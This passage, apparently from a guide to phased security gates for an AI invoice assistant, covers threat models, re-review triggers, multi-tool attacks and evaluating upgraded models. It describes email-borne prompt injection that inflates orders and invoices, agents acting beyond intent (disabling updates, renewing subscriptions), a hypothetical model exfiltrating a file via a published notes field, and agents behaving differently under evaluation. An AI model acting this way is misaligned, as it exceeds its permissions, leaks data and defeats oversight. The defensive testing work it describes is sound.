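3. Name the independent boundary on each path. A line in the prompt does not count.
4. If a path has no boundary, add one or withhold the change.
5. Rerun the tests whose conditions have changed, and write a test for each new path.

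Developers are more likely to keep the threat model current if it is close to their daily work. *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), advice on maintaining threat models from the security firm Trail of Bits, suggests options such as keeping the model in text files in the same repository as the code. A developer who adds a tool can then update the threat model in the same proposed change, and a reviewer can see at once if that update is missing.

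### Where STRIDE and ATLAS help

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*, 88% of respondents to a community survey included it in their company's approach.

Each heading prompts a question about a new component. If the assistant gets a connector to the purchase-order system, the team asks under "repudiation" whether the logs distinguish the assistant's edits from a clerk's. Under "elevation of privilege", it asks whether a supplier with no access to the orders could change one by emailing the assistant. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to act for them.

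MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It is most useful for planning tests, because a team can compare the listed techniques with the attacks its testers have tried.

The six agencies recommend ATLAS and the risk lists of OWASP, a software-security organisation, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models may not fully cover attacks unique to agents. A team reviewing an agent should also use OWASP's separate list for agentic applications.

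STRIDE and ATLAS are little help when there is no attacker. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. It has permission to do so, and nobody has deceived it. The invoice agent that renews a subscription on its own initiative is a similar case.

For harm of this kind, the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team starts with the losses it wants to prevent, then examines each command in the system and asks when it would be unsafe to give it, omit it, mistime it, or end it too soon or too late. Releasing a payment, for example, is unsafe if the order has changed since an employee last saw it. STPA requires the team to map how people, software and the agent control one another, so the manufacturer might reserve it for phases with irreversible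 effects.

### Triggers and calendar reviews

The table lists what triggers a re-review of the assistant and which gates each trigger reopens. A reopened gate requires rerunning only the tests that the change could affect.

| Trigger | Example | Gate to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or data source | The assistant starts reading suppliers' websites. | Phase 2, because strangers have a new way to reach the model. Phase 3 or 4 as well if the tool can change anything. |
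| Wider permission | The limit per invoice rises from $500 to $2,000. | Phase 4. The possible daily loss rises from $10,000 to $40,000. |
| Longer unattended operation | The office closes for ten days. | Phase 4. The assistant could pay out $100,000 before anyone looks. |
| Model upgrade | The provider retires the current model. | Phase 1, then each later gate in order. |
| Changed connector | An update adds an action. | The gate for the phase that allows such actions, and any later gate that depends on the same data. |
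| More users | The sales department starts using the assistant. | Phase 2 for the extra data, and phase 3 for the new reviewers. |
| Incident | A false bank change gets past a reviewer. | Every gate that relied on the failed control. |
| Newly published attack | Researchers hide instructions in a file type that suppliers use. | Phases 2 to 4, starting with a test of the new attack alone. |

After an incident or a new attack, the company may have to reduce the assistant's authority before the review begins. If someone has just got a false change to bank details past a reviewer, the company should suspend automatic payments to recently edited accounts while it investigates.

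Triggers work only for changes that somebody notices. In the agencies' procurement case, other agents came to rely on the first one gradually, and no single event would have prompted a review. Small changes can also add up. If the manufacturer reviews only additions of five or more mailboxes, it could add one a week, or 52 in a year, without a review. Measuring growth since the last passed gate would avoid this.

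A calendar review can find such changes, but only after a delay. A change made on a random day goes unreviewed for half the review interval on average, which is six months for an annual review and about six and a half weeks for a quarterly one. That is too long for a new payment permission. Most teams therefore need triggers for the changes they can detect and calendar reviews for the ones they miss. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) also recommends both periodic reviews and updates after certain events.

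The quarterly review can be short, but it should happen even in a quiet quarter. Staff compare the assistant's actual credentials, tools, mailboxes and users with those in the threat model, and investigate every difference. The agencies similarly advise organisations to compare their register of approved agents with those actually running.

### A read-only connector gains a write action

Suppose the assistant looks up purchase orders through a connector. When the assistant passed phase 4, the connector could only search and read. A later update adds an `amend_order` action, which changes the quantity or price on an existing order.

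The harness allows only actions on an approved list, so the assistant can't use the new amendment action yet. But the connector's credential may permit it. A tester therefore uses the credential to try 20 amendments directly, and the purchase-order system should refuse all 20. If the company doesn't want the feature, the review can end there.

Suppose the purchasing staff do want the action, because suppliers often write to change a quantity. Tracing it back to its inputs shows that any supplier's email could trigger it. Tracing it forward shows two serious effects.

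The purchase-order system automatically sends amended orders to the supplier. An order for 40 motors at $90 each costs $3,600. Two extra zeros on the quantity would raise that to $360,000, and the daily limit on the assistant's payments would not stop the company from committing to the purchase.

Second, the payment system checks invoices against these same orders. A dishonest supplier that is owed $200 could bill $480 and hide an instruction in the email to raise the order to $480. The invoice would then match an order that an employee had created, and the payment would go to a verified account.

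The threat model changes in three places:

- **Goods that nobody ordered.** This row no longer has an independent boundary, because the assistant can alter the record that the payment system relies on. To restore one, the manufacturer makes the payment system refuse any invoice for an order that the assistant has amended. An employee pays those invoices.
- **False edits.** This row now covers purchase orders as well as supplier records.
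- **Unwanted purchases.** This row is new. An employee has to approve each amendment, and the purchase-order system rejects any that raises an order's value by more than 10%.

The phase 3 gate reopens because the assistant can now edit another kind of record. Testers alter 100 amendments after approval, mix false quantity changes into the reviewers' ordinary work, and ask staff to restore 20 orders. They also attempt 50 amendments that exceed the 10% cap.

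At the phase 4 gate, testers amend 50 orders with the assistant's credential and submit matching invoices, all of which the payment system should refuse. They then repeat the 300-attempt injection test, this time trying to get an inflated invoice paid.

The rows about image addresses, strangers' accounts and network connections stay the same, so the team doesn't have to repeat the network script or the weekend drill. But it should rerun a sample of ordinary tasks, because the update also changed the tool descriptions that the model reads. The agencies warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

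### Why individually safe tools need a joint test

Both of the assistant's tools could have passed if tested separately. An employee approves each amendment, and the payment tool pays only invoices that match an order. The inflated invoice is paid only when the assistant uses one tool after the other and the employee who approves the amendment doesn't know that a payment depends on it.

Software usually checks whether each tool call is permissible by itself, but a series of permitted calls can give an agent more authority than any of the separate policies was meant to grant. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes this general problem and proposes merging the policies for all the tools in a session into one set of controls.

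*AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents against such attacks, explains that the sequence and details of the calls also matter. Reading a purchase order and then paying the invoice is ordinary work, but amending the order just before payment may be fraud. The harness is a natural place to check the sequence, but it may not detect what remote services do afterwards. In the manufacturer's case, it would detect the amendment but not the message that the purchase-order system then sends to the supplier.

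It would be unwise to rely on the model to notice a dangerous combination of tools. *STAC* (2025) tested agents on 483 attacks in which every tool call looked harmless by itself, and the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. The researchers had confirmed that each chain of calls worked in its test environment, so the figure doesn't show how often a random pair of tools is dangerous. The attacks also ran over several turns of conversation, and text planted in a single email might succeed less often.

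With *n* tools, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. An assistant with eight tools has 28 pairs, and a ninth tool adds eight more. The team can test only those eight, unless the update also changed the old pairs. OpenAI wants tests of such combinations to be a standard part of security testing. It warns, for example, that a command line paired with unrestricted network access can bypass controls at a higher level.

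Testing pairs of tools is not enough, because a harmful chain can involve three or more. The ninth tool also creates 28 new groups of three, and the tools in each group can run in several orders. Testers can keep the work manageable by starting from the worst effects, such as a large purchase or a leaked price list, and working back through the tools that could contribute to them.

### A stronger model replaces the old one

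Suppose the manufacturer's model provider later announces that it will retire the assistant's model, and the manufacturer chooses a stronger replacement. The assistant's tools and permissions stay the same.

When the manufacturer first tested isolation, it ran the network script and gave the old model 50 chances to move a file from a test copy of the company's systems to a server the testers owned. The old model failed every time, but a stronger one may find a route it missed, as Anthropic's incident agent did after its upgrade.

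Test results for fixed rules largely still hold when the model changes. The payment system will refuse a $501 invoice regardless of which model submits it, so the team doesn't have to repeat the 50 test payments that break the limits. The team does have to restart the tests that measured the model's behaviour.

| Threat | What the upgrade could change | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prices in an image address | The model may find other ways to put data in a draft. | Repeat the 300 hostile emails and open every draft. |
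| False bank details | The model may describe a bad edit more convincingly. | Repeat the reviewer test with items that the new model wrote. |
| Payment to a stranger's account | The account rule still holds, but nobody knows how often the model will attempt such a payment. | Repeat the 300 attempts and count the blocked ones. |
| Goods that nobody ordered | The model may find another way to make an invoice match. | Add this goal to the 300 attempts. |
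| Connection to an outside server | The model may find a route that the script missed. | Give the new model 50 chances to get a file out. |

In the last test, the team should try to bring out everything the model can do. The agencies suggest, for example, giving it the same prompt several times and keeping the best response. They also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so the team should watch for unusual behaviour after release too.

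Suppose the new model gets the file out in three of the 50 runs by copying its contents into the notes field of a supplier record, a field that the company's supplier portal publishes. The model never breaks a network rule, and the network script's result was correct, but nobody had thought of the portal as a way out.

The threat model therefore needs a new row. Live edits require approval, but an employee might approve a note that looks internal. The manufacturer stops the portal from publishing the field and tests that change directly. It then gives the model another 50 attempts. Even if all 50 fail, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is about 6%, so the manufacturer should keep the other controls on outgoing data.

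The new model starts in phase 1 and has to pass each gate before it gets the next permission. The old model can keep working in phase 4 in the meantime, so it's a good idea to start the new one well before the old one's retirement date. If the new model isn't ready by then, employees will have to pay the invoices.

### What OpenAI, the cyber agencies and EU law ask for

OpenAI asks companies to record clear triggers for re-review in the threat model. Its checklist calls for a review when an agent gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments that could change its impact, but it does not list a new model as a trigger.

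The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends evaluating agents at different levels of autonomy and under changes in tools, models and access to resources. It also recommends that organisations regularly test whether an agent can get around its guardrails, monitors, input filters and human approvals. The results should help them decide whether to expand or reduce the agent's authority.

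The guidance doesn't specify how often to test or what counts as a pass, but it does tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out phase 4 and perhaps phase 2, in which the assistant reads suppliers' bank details.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires a continuous risk management process throughout the life of a high-risk AI system, with "regular systematic review and updating". The process must take account of data gathered after the system goes on the market. Testing must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, much like the acceptance criteria for a phase gate.

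The article does not define "regular" or list changes that require a new test. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a fraud that costs only the manufacturer money would fall outside its main focus. An assistant that handles supplier invoices is probably not a high-risk system under the Act anyway. The manufacturer could still adopt the requirement to use information from live operation, for instance by including every blocked payment attempt in its next review.

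### How often teams update their threat models

Few companies appear to review their threat models as often as this advice implies. In a survey by Security Compass, which sells threat-modelling software, 45% of companies that do threat modelling did it for every release. The others did it once a year or only before a product's first release. The per-release rate was 60% in finance and insurance but 11% in the automotive industry. The survey had just 130 respondents, all from organisations with at least 500 developers, so the figures for single industries are especially uncertain.

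*Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023) helps explain why updates don't happen. It draws on interviews with 13 people at seven large organisations, who overwhelmingly agreed that threat models need periodic reassessment. In practice, system diagrams were often out of date or missing, teams followed up on findings ad hoc, and security staff had too little time to support every team. Later penetration tests tended to find problems that teams already knew about and hadn't fixed.

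These interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, before companies used agents widely, and the sample is too small for reliable percentages. Agents probably make the problem harder, because a connector or model can change without the company releasing new software of its own.

Several interviewees also opposed making threat modelling compulsory because they feared that developers would treat it as a formality. One warned that people would stop writing problems down. A phase gate could have the same effect if it required only a completed document. The manufacturer can reduce the risk by making the gate depend on tests of specific paths and letting the developers who made the change lead the review. A security specialist should still take part, because interviewees found that developers could do most of the work themselves but often missed threats an expert would see.

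## Checking whether the gates work and what they cost

Once the gates have run for a year, the manufacturer's auditor will want to know whether they have stopped anything dangerous and what they have cost. A full set of signed records doesn't show that the gates work, because a weak test also produces passing records. Most companies could collect the four figures below, but each can be explained in more than one way.

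| Figure | What it seems to show | How it can mislead | Extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews that fail | Whether the gate ever stops anything | The builds may all be good, or the tests may miss the faults. | Submit builds with planted faults. |
| Waivers open past their expiry date | Whether exceptions really end | Managers can renew a waiver so that it is never overdue. | Count the total days each criterion has gone unmet. |
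| Faults found after a gate that should have caught them | Whether the tests miss things | A company that doesn't look will find none. | Re-examine a sample of what passed. |
| Time spent waiting | What the gate costs | A quick approval may mean that nobody read the evidence. | Separate testing, repairs and waiting for a signature. |

### Gates that never fail anyone

Two companies' gates can have the same failure rate but let through very different numbers of faulty builds. Suppose each company reviews 100 builds and rejects five. At one, only five builds were faulty, and the gate stopped them all. At the other, 50 were faulty, and 45 got through.

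A gate that every team passes may be unnecessary, because earlier work already removes the faults, or ineffective, because its tests can't detect them. It may also work as a deterrent, if teams run the tests themselves and submit only what will pass. A short record is not enough to tell which, since twenty reviews without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

The automated gate that Maiorano studied rejected only the first two of 38 runs. Both had the same low score for cited evidence, so the gate may have caught one fault twice. When Maiorano recalculated the decisions without the safety criterion, none of them changed, because every safety score had been between 96% and 100%, above the 95% threshold. The assistant may have been safe throughout, or the safety tests may have been too easy.

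The auditor can test a gate by planting faults. For the phase 4 gate, a tester could prepare 20 builds that each break one criterion, for example by letting the assistant pay duplicate invoices, and submit them to the test environment along with ordinary builds. If the gate rejects 18 of the 20, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. The result applies only to faults like the ones the tester thought of. If a gate rejects nearly all the planted faults but has never failed a real build, the company can consider merging it with the previous gate.

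### Waivers, missed faults and waiting time

Since a credential should expire with its waiver, an overdue waiver points to a gap in enforcement. But having no overdue waivers is weak evidence that the gates work if managers can keep renewing waivers, as happened before the Challenger disaster. Three consecutive 30-day waivers leave a criterion unmet for 90 days without any of them being overdue.

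When a fault turns up after a gate, the auditor should check whether any criterion covered it. If one did, the test was too weak or somebody ignored the result. If none did, the threat model was incomplete. The number of such faults found also depends on how closely people monitor the system, so a rise or fall may not reflect a change in how well the gates work.

Re-examining a sample of what passed makes the figure depend less on luck. In Maiorano's study, a language model reviewed 40 responses that had passed the gate's checks, and it rejected nine for problems such as invented product features. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, because the model agreed moderately with one human rater and only slightly with the other.

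Waiting time also needs to be broken down by stage. If a change takes nine days to pass, with one day spent on testing, two on repairs and six waiting for a signature, another reviewer would help more than a shorter test. Teams may delay submitting a build until they are sure it will pass, which makes the gate look faster than it is.

A rough calculation can show whether a delay is worth its cost. Suppose the phase 4 gate delays the assistant by 15 working days. The assistant would have paid up to $10,000 of invoices a day and earned a 2% discount for paying early, so the delay costs at most $3,000 in lost discounts. A run of bad payments over an unattended weekend could cost $30,000. Leaving aside staff time, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of such a loss by more than ten percentage points.

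### Microsoft's vulnerability counts

Microsoft's main evidence for its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) was a count of flaws found after release. Microsoft had built Windows 2000 without the process and Windows Server 2003 with most of it, and Lipner and Howard compared the security bulletins (public notices that usually come with a fix) for the two. They also counted bulletins for SQL Server and Exchange over equal periods before and after updates that included a concentrated round of security work.

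Microsoft reported in 2004 that bulletins rated "critical" or "important" fell from 40 for Windows 2000 to 9 for Windows Server 2003 in the first 320 days after each release, a drop of 78%. For SQL Server, the number fell from 13 in the 15 months before the update to 3 in the 15 months after it. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gave figures of 62 and 24 for the two versions of Windows, a drop of 61%. The measured improvement therefore depends on the period and on which bulletins Microsoft counted.

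Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the underlying rate for SQL Server had not changed and bulletins arrived independently, a split as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2% of the time. For Windows, a split of 40 to 9 would be far rarer.

The cause of the drop is harder to determine. The two versions of Windows came out three years apart, with different code and different default settings, and there was no comparison group. SQL Server was the same product throughout, but researchers may have found its easiest flaws before the update. Microsoft also had to re-rate the old Windows 2000 bulletins, because its earlier scale had no "important" category. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) answered critics by saying that staff had applied the same rules to both products, but Microsoft was still rating its own products.

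The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* describes a dispute among security specialists over whether such counts could show that the SDL worked. When Microsoft later compared Windows Vista and XP in a similar way, one analyst told Computerworld that what attackers were targeting and how much trouble the patches caused mattered more.

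These counts can't isolate the effect of the SDL's gates, even if the SDL caused the whole improvement. The final review was only one part of the process, and Microsoft's security team valued threat modelling most. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, the company formally launched the process in July 2004, after Windows Server 2003 had shipped. Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims, although they described the SDL as effective in their conclusion.

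### Weapons programmes that started too early

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has studied what happens when projects move ahead without the knowledge they need. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reviews 104 of the Department of Defense's most expensive programmes. Some use a fast route that is meant to produce a working prototype or put equipment into use within five years.

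GAO rates each technology on a nine-point readiness scale and generally considers it mature at level 7. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the fast route with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Eleven started without identifying their critical technologies. One of them, the Army's XM30 combat vehicle programme, identified its critical technologies seven years after joining, and several turned out to be immature.

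Many of these programmes have struggled to deliver anything troops can use. GAO contrasts them with the F-15EX fighter, which began with technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

Stopping a program late can be expensive. An Air Force official recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion in spending. The Navy cut a class of frigates from 20 ships to two after years of design instability.

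GAO's findings support checking that the essential parts work before committing to the whole, but they are observational. Programmes with immature technologies may be more ambitious, and so more likely to run late under any rules. The F-15EX had a considerable advantage because it updates an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s. GAO measures delay, cost and usable equipment, so its findings are only indirect evidence about security.

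Many of these programmes had no firm gate for technology maturity, because Department of Defense policy does not clearly require mature technology on the fast route. GAO recommended that the department either require it or have programmes develop immature technologies separately, and the department agreed.

GAO also criticises rigid, step-by-step development. It warns that programmes that set all their requirements years in advance may deliver equipment that is already obsolete, and it prefers repeated cycles of design and testing. A company with agents can follow this advice by setting each threshold before its test but revising the criteria between phases.

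Eight of these programmes postponed tests or production decisions without making a corresponding change to the official date when the equipment would first be ready for use. An AI project can likewise appear to be on schedule if its launch date stays fixed while its security tests slip, so auditors should track the date of each gate as well as the launch date.

### No controlled comparison for AI projects

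Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of similar AI projects with and without gates. Maiorano's recalculations show which criterion led to the rejections, but not how the project would have gone without a gate. Maiorano also reports that no build that passed led to a later rejection, but both judgements came from the same gate.

A proper trial would have to be large because serious incidents are fairly rare. If 10% of projects without gates had a serious incident each year, and gates cut that to 5%, researchers would need about 430 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many agents, and even fewer would let half of them handle money or customer data without a gate.

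A smaller study could introduce gates in different departments at different times and count near misses, such as payments that the payment system blocked. Near misses are more common than losses, so differences would show up sooner. All the departments would need the same monitoring from the start. Otherwise, gated departments could look worse because better monitoring caught more of their near misses.

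### Whether late fixes cost many times more

Advocates of early security work often say that a fault costs 10 or 100 times more to fix late in a project than early on. If that were always true, early gates would save money even if they never prevented an attack.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced the claim to 1976, when programmers still used punched cards. Nearly every later source they followed led back to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm and his related work. One paper listed nine studies of what software errors cost, but only one contained real project data.

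Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each fault entered the software, when it was removed and how long the work took. The table shows the median time per fault, including the time spent finding it and checking the fix.

| Where the fault arose | Found early | Found in system test |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
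| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

The largest statistically significant increase in fix time was threefold, from 8 to 24 minutes, for planning faults found when developers tested individual pieces of code. No increase came close to a hundredfold, even among the slowest fixes.

The study is stronger evidence against a huge universal multiplier than against a modest one. Repair times varied widely, and the researchers set a strict standard for calling a difference real, so they could have missed a doubling in some groups. Most projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. All used the Team Software Process, a method of planning and logging work that came from the institute that employed two of the four researchers.

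Two other limits matter more for agents. The data stop before delivery, so they omit faults that customers or attackers found. The analysis also ignores severity, counting a spelling mistake in a comment the same as a flaw that exposes a database.

Preventing harm is therefore a stronger argument for early criteria than saving programmers' time. Suppose a coding mistake lets the assistant pay strangers, and fixing it takes 30 minutes whether it is found before or after launch. If staff don't notice it until three days after launch, the company may already have lost $30,000. If the mistake leaks confidential prices, fixing the code won't make them confidential again.

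Menzies and colleagues also accept that late changes may be very expensive in some complex systems. They give the example of an aircraft carrier, whose basic design is hard to alter once construction begins, although its radar displays can change often. Like the carrier's basic design, an agent's permissions can become hard to change, because workflows come to depend on them.

For faults that are easy to reverse, the study is a reason to have fewer early gates. The manufacturer could let clumsy wording in drafts through to phase 2 and improve it with employees' feedback, because an employee reads every draft and a late fix probably costs little more than an early one.

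### The objection that gates are too slow

*The Agentic SDLC* (Anderson, 2026), a paper published by the American insurer GEICO, argues that security gates can't keep pace with AI coding agents. Traditional gates depend on people writing code at human speed and reviewers being able to read it before release. A coding agent may revise a program hundreds of times a day, so the version reviewers approved in the morning may have been replaced by the afternoon.

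Anderson cites research in which critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds of AI revisions without security checks. He also cites a security company's figure that developers dismiss 65% of the issues AI tools raise in code review, and concludes that such review has effectively stopped working. But he reports elsewhere that nearly two-thirds of the warnings from one kind of code scanner were false alarms. If AI reviewers are similarly unreliable, many of those dismissals were correct.

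The objection is convincing for human review of every change. If an agent makes 300 changes a day and a person needs ten minutes to read each one, the company needs 50 hours of review a day. Even automated tests can fall behind. Maiorano's tests took about seven minutes per run, so testing 300 changes one after another would take about 34 hours. Anderson suggests rechecking at least every five revisions, and testing every fifth change would cut that to about seven hours.

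Each extra test added roughly six seconds in Maiorano's study. At that rate, a test with 300 attack attempts would take half an hour per run, or 150 hours a day for 300 daily changes. A company could run quick checks on every change, the longer suite several times a day, and the full attack test every night and before any increase in authority.

### What can replace a slow gate

Anderson wants most enforcement inside the coding agent, which would look up the company's security rules as it writes code. This could prevent many mistakes, but the agent may ignore a rule, and an attacker may change one. Anderson describes an attack that hid instructions in an agent's configuration files to make the agent produce compromised code. The checks that decide whether a change can go ahead should therefore run in a separate pipeline that the coding agent cannot edit.

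Automated checks can also miss real problems. In one study that Anderson cites, an AI filter removed 92.7% of a scanner's false alarms but also discarded about 22% of the real vulnerabilities. A company that uses such a filter should keep the discarded warnings and have someone examine a sample.

Runtime controls work at any speed of development. If the payment system rejects invoices over $500, it does so whether the assistant's code changed once that day or 300 times. Monitoring is a weaker substitute because it often detects harm only after it has begun, as in the manufacturer's Saturday drill.

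Anderson would keep gates as a safety net and a record for auditors, and he wants people to keep making high-stakes decisions such as approving production releases, exceptions and security architecture. He would drop manual threat modelling before coding begins, and would drop one-off penetration tests where automated attacks run continuously. He points out that many badly insecure AI-written applications had never been through any security process, so their flaws are not evidence that gates fail.

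The manufacturer can reserve human gates for increases in authority, which are much rarer than code changes. Software can send a change to a person if it affects credentials, tools, network rules, payment limits or approval steps, and let other changes proceed once they pass the automated tests. If the company makes 300 code changes a day but expands the assistant's authority once a month, its reviewers make one decision for about every 9,000 code changes.

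This arrangement fails if an ordinary code change can increase authority without anyone noticing. A coding agent that can edit the payment system could raise the $500 limit while tidying up a file. The manufacturer should keep the code that sets the limit where the agent can't change it. It should also have a script submit a $501 invoice to a test copy of the current payment system every day to confirm that the system rejects it.
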